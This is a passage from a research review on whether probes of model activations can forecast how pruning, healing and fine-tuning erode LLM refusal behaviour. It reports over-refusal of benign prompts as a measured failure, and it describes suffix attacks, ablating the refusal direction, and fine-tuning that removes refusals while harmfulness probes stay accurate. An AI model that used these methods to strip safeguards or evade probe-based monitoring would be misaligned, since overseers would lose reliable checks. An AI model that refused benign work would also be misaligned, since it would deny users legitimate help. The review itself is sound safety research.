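|---|---|---|---|---|---|
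| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of 16 | 75% | 0.66 | 0.26 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7 of 28 | 80% | 0.46 | 0.17 | 37% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 4 of 24 | 77% | 0.48 | 0.14 | 29% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 of 16 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |

After pruning, three of the four models had lost more than 60% of their ability to treat unsafe and benign prompts differently. A developer using the uncorrected score would think that pruning had removed at most a quarter of each model's safety.

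### The healing data

The healing data came from six pools, one for each of five skills (including safety) and one for general instructions. The unpruned model wrote all the answers, so healing trains the pruned model to imitate the original on whatever data is mixed from these pools. Most healing runs used one million tokens.

Three mixtures for Qwen divide the tokens differently among six pools. The *uniform* mixture takes a sixth of its tokens from each pool. The *damage-proportional* mixture gives each pool tokens in proportion to how far pruning lowered the matching score. Calculated from the test scores, the safety pool's share would be about 5%, but the team measured damage on a separate set of prompts, so the actual share may differ. For the third mixture, a planning program ran 21 short trial heals and then chose the shares, giving the safety pool no tokens. The table's refusal rates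 for the uniform and damage-proportional mixtures are calculated from the published safety scores and over-refusal figures.

| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety share of healing data | Unsafe prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | | 97% | 51% | 0.46 |
| Uniform | 17% | 99% | 59% | 0.40 |
| Damage-proportional | about 5% | 68% | 9% | 0.59 |
| Planned | 0% | 50% | 6% | 0.44 |

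Healing on the uniform mixture restored the original behaviour, including the refusal of more than half of the benign prompts. Healing on 4.48 million tokens of the same mixture changed little, and the model refused 52% of benign prompts. The model that was healed without safety examples refused only half of the unsafe prompts and almost none of the benign ones.

Both models have a refusal gap close to the original's 0.46, although one is very cautious and the other rather permissive. The gap was useful earlier for identifying a model that refuses everything, but it barely distinguishes these models, so a forecast has to predict the two refusal rates separately.

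A small amount of safety data may be enough to restore refusal. The damage-proportional mixture gave the widest gap, although the mixtures also differ in their other ingredients, and with only 100 prompts of each kind, chance could have affected the result considerably. The share of safety data in that mixture depended partly on the scoring method, and chance-corrected scores would have given safety about 12% of the tokens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) also restored refusal with few examples, in unpruned models that had lost it through harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless samples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that refuses too many harmless requests could also reach 0%, so this kind of repair needs to be tested on both harmful and harmless prompts.

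Results differed in other model families. SmolLM2 refused 75% of unsafe and 21% of benign prompts after uniform healing, but 43% and 8% after one version of the planned mixture. OLMo refused about 80% of unsafe and 15% of benign prompts after either uniform or planned healing.

The refusal gap of the Qwen model healed without safety examples rose from 0.17 to 0.44, although the earlier argument about training loss implies that nothing should have repaired its refusals. The most likely reason is that refusal relies on many of the same mechanisms as other abilities. A model has to parse a request and write a coherent sentence to refuse, and training on function calls and general instructions repairs both abilities. The original model's answers in the training data may also have included a few refusals of ordinary instructions. A developer who heals on web text or customer-service transcripts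 would not get the benefit of those refusals.

### What the model alone cannot reveal

All three Qwen models started from the same pruned weights and were healed on different data mixtures. Any measurement made before healing, including a probe score, is therefore the same for all three, but their refusal rates after healing ranged from 50% to 99%. The single forecast with the smallest worst-case error, about 75%, would still miss the lowest and highest rates by about 25 points. The forecast needs information about the healing data, which could come from a description of the mixture or from a short trial run.

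A probe would have little to predict about how well healing works in these four models when the data include refusals. Pruning alone reduced their refusal gaps to between 29% and 64% of the original values, but after uniform healing all four were between 87% and 112%. SmolLM2 lost the largest share of its gap to pruning, yet its gap after healing was wider than the original. A probe could still be useful if a deeper cut destroyed the information that healing needs, but none of these cuts seems to have done so.

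### Light cuts and heavy cuts

These losses seem to conflict with the dense control in the previous section, where lightly pruned models kept refusing until their output became incoherent. The two studies even tested the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

The two studies agree that maths suffers more than refusal. The four models of Dhoka and colleagues kept at most 7% of their maths score, compared with 29% to 64% of their refusal gap. Averaged over the four families and corrected for chance, function calling and maths suffered most, while only instruction following held up better than safety. The studies disagree about the pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose refusal rate on unsafe prompts stayed above 96% in one and fell to 51% or less in the other.

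Much of that difference comes from how each team treats broken answers. Azizi and colleagues discard them before calculating the refusal rate, while Dhoka and colleagues keep them and count any without a refusal phrase as failures to refuse. The next table applies Dhoka and colleagues' rule to Azizi and colleagues' results for Qwen, by multiplying the refusal rate among intact answers by the share of answers that are intact.

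| Layers removed from 28 | Intact answers to harmful prompts | Refusals among intact answers | Refusals among all answers, if no broken answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 72.3% | 97.9% | 71% |
| 2 | 44.2% | 96.5% | 43% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 97.8% | 34% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 100% | 23% |

With four layers removed, the refusal rate for the same answers is 98% or 34%, depending on the rule used to count refusals. The last column is a lower bound, because an answer can open with "I'm sorry" and then break down. Even so, the figures with two to six layers removed are close to the 29% to 51% that Dhoka and colleagues report after heavier pruning.

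The measured refusal rate also depends on the judge. A search for stock refusal phrases counts nonsense as an answer unless it contains one of the phrases. The guard model that Azizi and colleagues use scored some broken text from the looped models as harmful compliance, but it seems to have scored nonsense from heavily pruned dense models as refusal. With six layers removed, the guard model and its supplementary phrase search classified 88.5% of the intact answers to harmless prompts as refusals. Many of these were probably nonsense that passed the repetition filter, so the 100% in the table is poor evidence that the model was still refusing.

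The number of layers removed explains most of what remains. Among intact answers, Qwen kept 81% of its refusal gap with one layer removed, 73% with two, 65% with four and 21% with six. Dhoka and colleagues removed seven layers, from two different places in the model, and it kept 37%. The numbers are not strictly comparable, since the prompts and the deleted layers differ, but in both studies heavy cuts reduced refusal far more than light ones. Removing one layer from Llama may also have done more harm than its scores suggest. It kept at least 75% of every score except maths, but with two layers removed it also kept 75% of its safety score, even though it had lost more than 60% of its refusal gap.

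Neither study found an unhealed dense model that worked well and had stopped refusing. A developer would notice the broken language before the missing refusals, but healing removes that warning. After the planned heal, Qwen had recovered 58% to 77% of its original scores on structured output, function calling, instruction following and knowledge, but it refused only half of the unsafe prompts. Fluency returned faster than refusal, roughly as results from the looped models had suggested. It is unclear how dangerous this is, because nobody judged whether the answers to unsafe prompts contained real help.

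### Removing weights instead of layers

Most research on refusal after compression leaves every layer in place. Chhabra and Khalili set half of the individual weights to zero in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, then looked for the refusal direction again with the difference-of-averages recipe. One of their pruning methods removes the smallest weights. The other, Wanda, also considers how strongly the inputs to a weight are active, and scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

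$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

The activations $X_j$ come from calibration texts, so a developer can influence which weights survive by choosing those texts. The team tried one set of general instructions and one set of harmful requests paired with refusals.

A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model. Ablating it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. But the best direction often came from a different layer or token than in the original model. In the original Llama 2, it came from layer 14 at the last token of the chat template. After pruning, it came from the fifth token from the end, and from layer 12 in two of the three pruning set-ups. In Llama 3, the layer moved from 12 to 13 with the refusal calibration set and stayed at 12 with the general one. Quantization changed neither the layer nor the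 token, and the cosine similarity with the original direction was 0.99 or higher.

The table gives the pruned models' cosine similarities and their attack success rates, meaning the share of 100 harmful prompts that a model did not recognisably refuse. The plain requests omit the chat template, and models are less likely to refuse without it. The suffix attack appends text optimised to prevent refusal.

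| Model | Cosine with original direction | Plain requests | Suffix attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original | | 16% | 9% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with refusal data | 0.35 | 17% | 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with general data | 0.54 | 17% | 24% |
| Llama 2, smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 3, original | | 1% | 1% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with refusal data | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with general data | 0.90 | 4% | 13% |

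Chhabra and Khalili conclude that the shift in direction explains why pruned models are less safe than quantized ones. Their results fit that difference between pruning and quantization, but they offer little support for the explanation when pruned models are compared with each other. Two pruned versions of Llama 2 have almost the same cosine (0.35 and 0.34), yet one answers 17% of plain requests and the other 60%. In both Llama models, Wanda with refusal data moved the direction further than Wanda with general data, but left the model safer against the suffix attack.

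The cosine is also hard to interpret when the two directions come from different layers or tokens, because two such vectors could differ even within one unmodified model. The recipe picks the best of many candidates, so a slight change in the model can shift the choice to a nearly equal candidate from a different layer or token. The cleanest comparison is Llama 3 with general data, where the layer and token stayed the same and the cosine was 0.90. Even so, the success rate of the suffix attack rose from 1% to 13%.

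There are also reasons to be cautious about the 60% figure. Removing the smallest weights damages a model badly, which is why the team left out Llama 3, and a search for refusal phrases counts broken text as a successful attack. The missing template matters even more. When the team restored it and varied the decoding settings instead, only 1% of the attacks on the same pruned Llama 2 succeeded.

Chhabra and Khalili then tried to repair the pruned models by slightly amplifying what one layer writes along the original refusal direction. With $r$ for that direction and $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.02, each output matrix in the layer becomes

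$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} W.$$

Strengthening the original direction in Llama 2 pruned with general data reduced the success rate of the suffix attack by 41%, to about 14%. In the version with a 60% success rate on plain requests, it reduced the rate by only 20%, to about 48%. The original direction still influences the pruned models, but strengthening it does not undo most of the worst damage.

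A frozen probe that reads layer 14 at the last token could detect a weaker refusal signal simply because the signal has moved to another layer or token in the pruned model. A developer could guard against this by fitting new probes at several layers and tokens after pruning, but the forecast would then no longer come from the original model alone.

The calibration results also suggest that pruning, like healing, preserves the behaviors represented in its data. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* applies the same idea while the model runs. When a prompt resembles known harmful ones, the method keeps the internal channels that are most active on harmful prompts. With 30% of channels removed, one model refused 57% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 38% under the ordinary version of the method and 32% under random removal. Toxicity fell at the highest levels of pruning, but the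 paper cautions that this may only be because the text became duller and less coherent.

### How suddenly refusal fails

A developer choosing how much to prune would like to know whether refusal fades gradually or collapses at some point. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to prune LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a model that answers questions about images, to four levels. They tested it on 420 harmful inputs, with the harm in either the text or the image. A language model sorted the answers into genuine refusals, incoherent failures and coherent compliance. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

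| Weights removed | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Harmful compliance | Refusals among coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39% |
| 10% | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38% |
| 20% | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 36% |
| 30% | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 33% |
| 50% | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 28% |

The sharp transition that Elluru and colleagues describe between 30% and 50% pruning is in coherence. The share of incoherent answers rose almost sixfold, while refusal among the coherent ones declined fairly steadily from the start. Harmful compliance was lowest at 50%, so a developer who tracked only that number would have picked the most damaged model as the safest. The study has no measurements between 30% and 50%, so it cannot show how abrupt the change was.

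The team then tested whether refusal depends on a few identifiable components. They copied activations from harmless runs into harmful ones, one component at a time, and ranked the components by how much this shifted the model toward refusing or complying. The projector, which translates image features for the language model, ranked first, followed by attention modules in layers 13 to 16. If this ranking showed where refusal is vulnerable, pruning the top components should weaken refusal most.

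Removing half of the weights in the 30 highest-ranked components left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, almost the same as the 32.6% average for random sets of 30. Pruning only the projector left a rate of 35.8%. Pruning the 51 components outside the top group left a lower rate, 27.7%, and made 12.6% of the answers incoherent.

The test has two weaknesses. A random 30 of the 81 components will include about 11 of the top 30, and the test removes half of the weights in each component rather than the whole component, so an essential component could survive. The result is still discouraging for forecasts based on location, because where the model distinguishes harmful from harmless inputs did not predict which cuts would damage refusal. A probe provides the same general kind of information, and deleting whole layers is a harsher intervention than removing some of their weights.

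### Task scores as a substitute

Ordinary benchmarks may not make up for these limits of probes, because a model that keeps its abilities doesn't necessarily keep its refusals. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested 17 combinations of model and compression method, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained task performance and retained safety. For truthfulness, robustness and ethics, the correlation with retained task performance was between 0.73 and 0.90.

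Four of the combinations show that the two are only loosely connected. The last one removed half of the model's layers and then trained the rest to imitate the original model (distillation). All figures are percentages of the uncompressed model's score, so they can exceed 100%.

| Model and compression | Knowledge kept | Reasoning kept | Safety kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, half of weights removed by Wanda | 84 | 40 | 101 |
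| Qwen, half of weights removed by Wanda | 90 | 79 | 77 |
| Llama, 4-bit quantization by GPTQ | 100 | 81 | 84 |
| Llama, half of layers removed, then distilled | 92 | 47 | 86 |

With the same pruning method, Llama lost most of its reasoning but none of its measured safety, while Qwen lost less reasoning and nearly a quarter of its safety. Quantization with GPTQ left Llama's knowledge intact but lowered its safety about as much as removing half of its layers. This result qualifies the earlier finding that quantization doesn't harm refusal. Chhabra and Khalili tested two other quantization methods, and a result for one method may not hold for another.

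A correlation from 17 combinations is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true value of 0.4 in either direction. The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and avoidance of over-refusal. As with the balanced score of Dhoka and colleagues, a model that refuses nothing still scores points on the last part, so the percentages may understate the damage. The jailbreak part is also noisy, because its automatic judge agreed with human labels on only 61.5% of the jailbreak answers that von Rad and colleagues checked, and such noise pushes a correlation towards zero. Benchmarks might therefore predict refusal somewhat better than −0.04 suggests, but a developer who relied on them would have missed the loss in the pruned Qwen.

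## Fine-tuning that leaves the probe accurate and removes refusal

When a developer prunes a model and then heals it by fine-tuning, the effects of the two steps are hard to separate. Several experiments isolate the effect of fine-tuning by using models that still have all their layers. In some of them, the model stops refusing, but a harmfulness probe ranks prompts almost as well as it did before fine-tuning.

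### Six models before and after

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models from four families on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and include Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and two sizes of OLMo 2. The team varied the number of pairs from 5 to 100 and repeated each run with three random seeds.

An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a stock refusal phrase near the start and reads as fluent text. By this rule, the original models refused 91% to 100% of harmful prompts from AdvBench. After training on 100 pairs, they refused at most 6%, and a guard model rated 84% to 98% of their answers unsafe.

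The team fitted logistic probes on each original model at four depths, from 30% to 75% of the way up the layers, using the last token of 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. For models fine-tuned on 100 pairs, the frozen probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across 72 results (six models, four depths and three seeds). Cross-validated probes on the original Llama had AUROCs of 0.958 to 0.973.

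The frozen probe's scores somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the activations are new but come from the same 400 prompts that the team used to fit the probe. In a stricter test on Llama, with separate prompts for fitting and testing, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, while a classifier using only the prompts' words scored 0.813. The probe's ranking clearly survives, but its lowest AUROC is barely above the word classifier's score.

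Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, report a similar result for three models used to write code. They fine-tuned the models on 300 harmful examples, then fitted new probes to them. In the late layers these probes had an AUROC above 0.97, while 97% to 98% of harmful cybersecurity requests succeeded. A new probe can adapt to changes from the training, so this is a weaker test than a frozen probe. Tian and colleagues note that their result does not prove the original safety mechanism is unchanged.

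These results are worse for forecasting than an ordinary missed prediction, because the probe's AUROC gives little sign that refusal is gone, even when the probe is run on the fine-tuned model itself.

### A shift that AUROC cannot register

If the frozen probe keeps its original threshold, however, its accuracy is at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 results. A classifier that gave every prompt the same label would score 0.50.

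A uniform shift in the probe's scores leaves AUROC unchanged but can change accuracy. In an example with six invented prompts, the probe classifies a prompt as harmful if its score is above zero, and fine-tuning lowers every score by 4.

| Prompt | Score before | Verdict before | Score after | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 3 | harmful | −1 | benign |
| Harmful B | 2 | harmful | −2 | benign |
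| Harmful C | 1 | harmful | −3 | benign |
| Benign D | −1 | benign | −5 | benign |
| Benign E | −2 | benign | −6 | benign |
| Benign F | −3 | benign | −7 | benign |

The probe classifies all six prompts correctly before the shift. Afterwards, every harmful prompt still scores higher than every benign one, so AUROC remains 1, but the probe labels every harmful prompt benign and its accuracy falls to one half.

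Fine-tuning can cause such a shift by adding the same vector $v$ to the activations of every prompt. The probe's raw score is $s = w^\top x + b$, so the new score is

$$s' = w^\top (x + v) + b = s + w^\top v.$$

The extra term is the same for all prompts and cancels in every comparison between two of them.

Real shifts are not this uniform, since AUROC does fall in some of the models. But accuracy tended to be lower the further the average score had moved, with a rank correlation of −0.80. A related test had twice as many harmful prompts as benign ones, so calling everything benign would give an accuracy of 0.33. Several frozen probes had accuracies between 0.33 and 0.39, so their scores must have moved far enough toward benign that they rated nearly every prompt benign, as in the example.

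Resetting the probe's threshold recovers some of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't make the model refuse again. Lee and colleagues set the new threshold using 100 benign prompts from the fine-tuned model, so that the probe would classify about 5% of them as harmful. On the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, accuracy reached 0.96 to 0.97 at layer 9 but only 0.63 to 0.70 at layer 24, and in some other cases the new threshold did worse than the old one. In the stricter test on Llama, average accuracy (with both classes weighted equally) rose from 0.60 to 0.71.

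A simple shift along the refusal direction does not fully explain the lost refusals, at least in these two models. The later layers might respond to harmfulness only above some fixed level, in which case a general drop in the signal would switch refusal off and putting the signal back should restore it. To test this, the team added the original model's refusal direction to the activations of the damaged models, at several strengths and over several ranges of layers. On Llama, the best attempt brought refusal back to 37%, compared with 92% in the original. One attempt on Qwen reached 98%, but that model also refused 66% of plainly benign prompts, none of which the original had refused.

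Training can also produce the shift directly. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the starting models included a Llama 3 8B whose refusals directional ablation had removed. The researchers wanted to make it safe by using a probe's score as the training signal. With one linear probe, the loss for the activation $h$ of each token in the model's answer is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + z(h)\big),$$

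where $z(h)$ is the probe's raw score for harmfulness. This loss is zero once the score is below −1, whatever the answer says. A second term keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary instructions close to the original.

A model can lower the loss from a frozen probe by making the shift shown in the table, which explains the failure described earlier, from *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*. When the researchers kept refitting the probe during training, such a shift lowered the loss only briefly, and harmful answers became much rarer.

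A new probe fitted to the safer models had about the same AUROC as one fitted to the original. A new probe's AUROC can therefore be equally high whether or not the model helps with harmful requests. These probes were applied to the model's answers rather than its prompts, which limits the comparison with Lee and colleagues, but both experiments show that probes can rank examples well in models that behave very differently.

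### What safety training adds to the score

Two controls from Lee and colleagues suggest that a probe's high AUROC mostly does not come from safety training, which makes it weaker evidence of refusal.

The first is the lexical baseline described earlier. The frozen probes beat it in 67 of the 72 results, so the activations usually contain information beyond the vocabulary.

For the second control, the team fitted probes to the base versions of three of the chat models. Each base model received the same tokens as its chat version, so only the weights differed.

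| What the classifier sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | 0.834 to 0.846 |
| Activations of the base models | 0.907 to 0.944 |
| Activations of the chat models | 0.946 to 0.976 |

Each chat model scored higher than its base model at every depth, but only by 0.026 to 0.043. Measured from 0.5, the base models reach 91% to 94% of the chat models' score. Most of what the probe's score measures therefore predates safety training. Fine-tuning is also unlikely to remove it, because distinguishing a question about explosives from one about gardening helps a model answer either.

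Lee and colleagues took both classes of prompts from one dataset because the more usual contrast, AdvBench against the everyday instructions in Alpaca, is too easy. Words alone separate those two sets with an AUROC of 0.992. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses that contrast to compare the base Llama 3 8B with two variants that had received different safety training. Probes reach about 99.7% accuracy on all three models, at early, middle and final layers. The paper warns that the probe may be picking up the source or phrasing of the prompts. Because the words alone separate the prompts so well, this result is very little evidence about the models and could not have revealed any difference between them.

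### Restoring refusal at one depth

The probe's position in the model may be informative even if its score is not. A developer might find the layers where refusal breaks and expect fine-tuning to weaken refusal only when it changes those layers.

Lee and colleagues looked for these layers by *activation patching*. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's, first for the whole prompt and then for each word of the answer. The layers above the patch kept their fine-tuned weights.

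Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the refusal rate was 0% to 5% with the patch at layer 12, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and 90% to 93% at layer 18, close to the original model's rate. Copying activations from a harmless prompt did not restore refusal, so the effect depends on what the original model had computed about the request. The other five models showed a similar jump at roughly half to four fifths of their depth.

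Freezing the lower layers did not preserve refusal. The team tried it because the upper layers can evidently still turn a good internal state into a refusal after fine-tuning, which suggested that the lower layers needed protection. They froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama and repeated the training on 100 harmful pairs, so that only the top 14 layers could change. Refusal fell to between 0% and 1%, as it had without the freeze. In the other five models, each frozen up to its own measured depth, it fell to 4% or less.

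When the team patched the new Llama, the step at which refusal returned had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The first map correctly showed where the damage was in the first model, but the damage was there because training had been able to change those layers. The second run shows that a developer relying on that map would have been wrong to think the upper layers were safe to train.

The freeze had some benefits. Among answers to harmful prompts, the share that contained no stock refusal but were rated safe by a guard model rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of those answers included a legal or ethical warning. Freezing also helped when harmful data were rare. With 5 harmful examples among 100, the frozen Llama refused 74% to 92% of harmful prompts, while the unfrozen model refused 10% or less. With 15 harmful examples, the frozen model refused only 8% to 14%. A provider could use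 a freeze to protect against slight, accidental contamination of a customer's data.

Location is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless the developer also knows what the training data contain and which weights the training can change. Pruning, which this experiment did not test, makes forecasting harder because it removes some of the layers where the damage or repair might otherwise occur. In the earlier tests on pruned vision-language models, the components most involved in refusal were not the ones whose pruning hurt it most.

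### Harmless training data

Few developers fine-tune on harmful requests, so the effect of ordinary data matters more in practice. *When Safety Routing Breaks* fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca instruction data that contained no harmful requests or refusals. A language model then judged how many of their answers to a separate set of harmful requests were unsafe.

One version of Llama, trained to refuse with direct preference optimisation, gave no unsafe answers at first. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, 67% of its answers were unsafe. With 5,000 instructions instead, the figure was 68%.

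The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers for the other versions. "Extra safety" means the researchers had trained the model further on 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusal.

| Model | Before | 100 instructions, all weights | 100 instructions, LoRA | 5,000 instructions, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, extra safety (256) | 0.0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
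| Llama, extra safety (10,000) | 0.0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, extra safety (256) | 0.0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, extra safety (10,000) | 0.0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

The training method mattered more than the model's initial safety. A model that gave no unsafe answers before fine-tuning could end up worse than one that gave a few. Both models with 256 extra safety examples did worse than the ordinary versions after full fine-tuning on 100 instructions.

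Full fine-tuning also weakened the models' general abilities. The ordinary Llama's MMLU score fell from 68.6 to 55.0 after those 100 instructions, a large loss on a test where guessing earns 25. Some of its missing refusals may be due to this wider damage. That explanation is less likely for Qwen, whose MMLU score fell only from 74.3 to 69.7 while its unsafe answers rose from 7% to 64%.

Since healing usually uses LoRA, the last two columns are closer to what a developer of pruned models would do. With 100 instructions, LoRA did little harm to most of the models, and the two ordinary ones even became slightly safer. With 5,000 instructions, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 9% to 59%. Healing runs are often longer still, although their data may also include some refusals, as Dhoka and colleagues' data did.

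Choosing the data carefully helped only a little. The researchers used two published methods to select the 100 instructions whose training gradients conflicted least with safety. Full fine-tuning on these instructions still made more than half of Llama's answers unsafe.

This study used a *logit lens* instead of a harmfulness probe. A logit lens converts the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. After fine-tuning, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the scores for words that begin to comply rose earlier and higher. Some of the ability to refuse was clearly intact, because starting the answer with a refusal phrase reduced the share of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. This fits the earlier finding that a few safety examples can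 repair such models.

However, a model that is likely to open with a refusal can still go on to produce harmful content. Tian and colleagues examined a Qwen code model after harmful fine-tuning and found 32 requests for which the probability of opening with a refusal was at least 0.9. The model produced harmful content for 22 of them. A refusal probe that reads the end of the prompt could wrongly predict refusal in such cases, because it predicts only how the answer begins.

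The study also used activation patching and places the damage in the final layer. Copying the original model's final-layer activations at the first word of the answer restored 97% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. But only the conversion into words comes after the final layer, so this patch would restore most of the original model's preference wherever the damage lay. Lee and colleagues use a last-layer patch as the upper limit for judging other patches. A patch at a single position in the middle layers may also look weak regardless of where the damage is, because later layers can still use the unpatched tokens of the prompt. The two studies' results on where refusal fails are therefore not comparable.

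### Probes carried over to successor models

*When Safety Routing Breaks* does not test whether a frozen probe survives harmless fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* comes closer, by applying probes to models that developers had trained much more heavily. It uses four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, along with a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models were fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples prepared with the larger DeepSeek-R1.

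The probes were trained on the base models with XSTest prompts, and each test used a type of prompt left out of training. AUROC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On prompts from OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The rotation of the harmfulness direction, by 17 to 35 degrees, sounds large, but a short calculation shows why the probe hardly suffers. Suppose the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width, and let $d'$ be the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. Then

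$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a rotation by an angle $\theta$ is the only change, and the classes form round clouds, the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation. For 30 degrees this is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90.

On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe could achieve, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predicted. This is probably because some of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, and movement in those directions doesn't affect its score. The rotation was not specific to safety, since directions built from arbitrary labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", mostly rotated by similar amounts in these models. A developer who measured a rotation of 30 degrees would therefore learn little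 about either the probe or refusal.

Thresholds were less reliable, as they had been after harmful fine-tuning. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign but harmful-sounding prompts in OR-Bench on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. This is partly because these probes, like others described earlier, respond to wording. A classifier given only the text scored 0.640 on OR-Bench, compared with 0.669 for the weakest of the four probes.

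The study does not measure whether any of the models refuse. However, the chat models had gone through the training that normally teaches models to refuse, and the probe's AUROC barely changed. Together with the results of Lee and colleagues, this suggests that AUROC changes little whether a model starts or stops refusing.

### Why unrelated training might erode refusal

Fine-tuning a model on an unrelated task, such as summarising or arithmetic, can affect refusal. If refusal depends on only a few directions among the model's billions of weights, updates for such a task should almost always miss those directions at the start of training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that this stops being true as training continues.

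Their theory treats an aligned skill, such as refusal, as a set of good answers to which the model gives high probability. Near the original weights $\theta^*$, a change $\Delta\theta$ lowers the average log-probability of these answers by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's answers respond to each change in the weights. The theory then makes three assumptions:

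1. Only a few directions in $F$ have a large effect, so the skill is fragile along those and robust along the rest.
2. The first step of fine-tuning is nearly at right angles to the fragile directions.
3. As the weights change, so does the direction of the next step, and it turns towards the fragile directions.

A model with two weights is enough to show the consequence. Let $a$ be a weight that the new task needs and $b$ a weight on which refusal depends, both starting at zero, and let the training loss be $L = -a - kab$ for some small positive $k$. Training moves each weight against its gradient:

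$$\frac{da}{dt} = 1 + kb, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = ka.$$

At first $b$ does not move. But $a$ grows roughly as $t$, which makes $b$ grow as $kt^2/2$. If refusal has sensitivity $F$ to this weight, the damage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}F b^2 \approx \tfrac{1}{8}F k^2 t^4.$$

The damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the damage by 16. This could explain why refusal sometimes appears stable for a while and then fails quickly. It also means that a check at the start of training, which would find no movement towards $b$, could be falsely reassuring.

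The result holds only for a short time after training begins, and it assumes that the original model is already optimal for the skill. More importantly, it depends mainly on the third assumption, which Springer and colleagues do not test directly because the calculation takes too much compute for large models. They do confirm that $F$ is concentrated in a few directions. So the theory shows how harmless training could erode refusal, but not that this happens in practice.

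Their experiments also show that the damage varies more between models than their description of it as unavoidable suggests. They fine-tuned two small chat models and had a language model rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. After LoRA training on 100 grade-school maths problems, the score of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while that of Llama 3.2 3B went from 1.11 to 1.10. After full fine-tuning on the same problems, the scores were 3.42 for Qwen and 1.38 for Llama. LoRA did not protect Qwen, in contrast to its effect on the larger models in the table above.

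Springer and colleagues also calculate an *overlap score* by putting the actual change in the weights into the formula with $F$. After full fine-tuning, the score was mostly higher for the datasets that did serious damage than for the benign ones, with one clear exception. After LoRA training, it did not clearly separate the two groups. The score also can't be computed until fine-tuning is finished, when a developer can already run the model and count its refusals.

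## A fragility score computed before fine-tuning

*Skin-Deep* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far to forecast the loss of refusal from activations. Before fine-tuning begins, its method reduces the unmodified model's activations to one number, the *Geometric Fragility Score*. A higher score should mean that fine-tuning removes refusals more easily.

### From activations to one number

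The method compares a chat model with the base model it was trained from. The team runs both models on the same 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions of matching lengths, and records the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. The main ranking uses prompts without a chat template.

At each layer, *contrastive principal component analysis* (contrastive PCA) looks for a direction along which the activations vary a lot in the chat model but very little in the base model:

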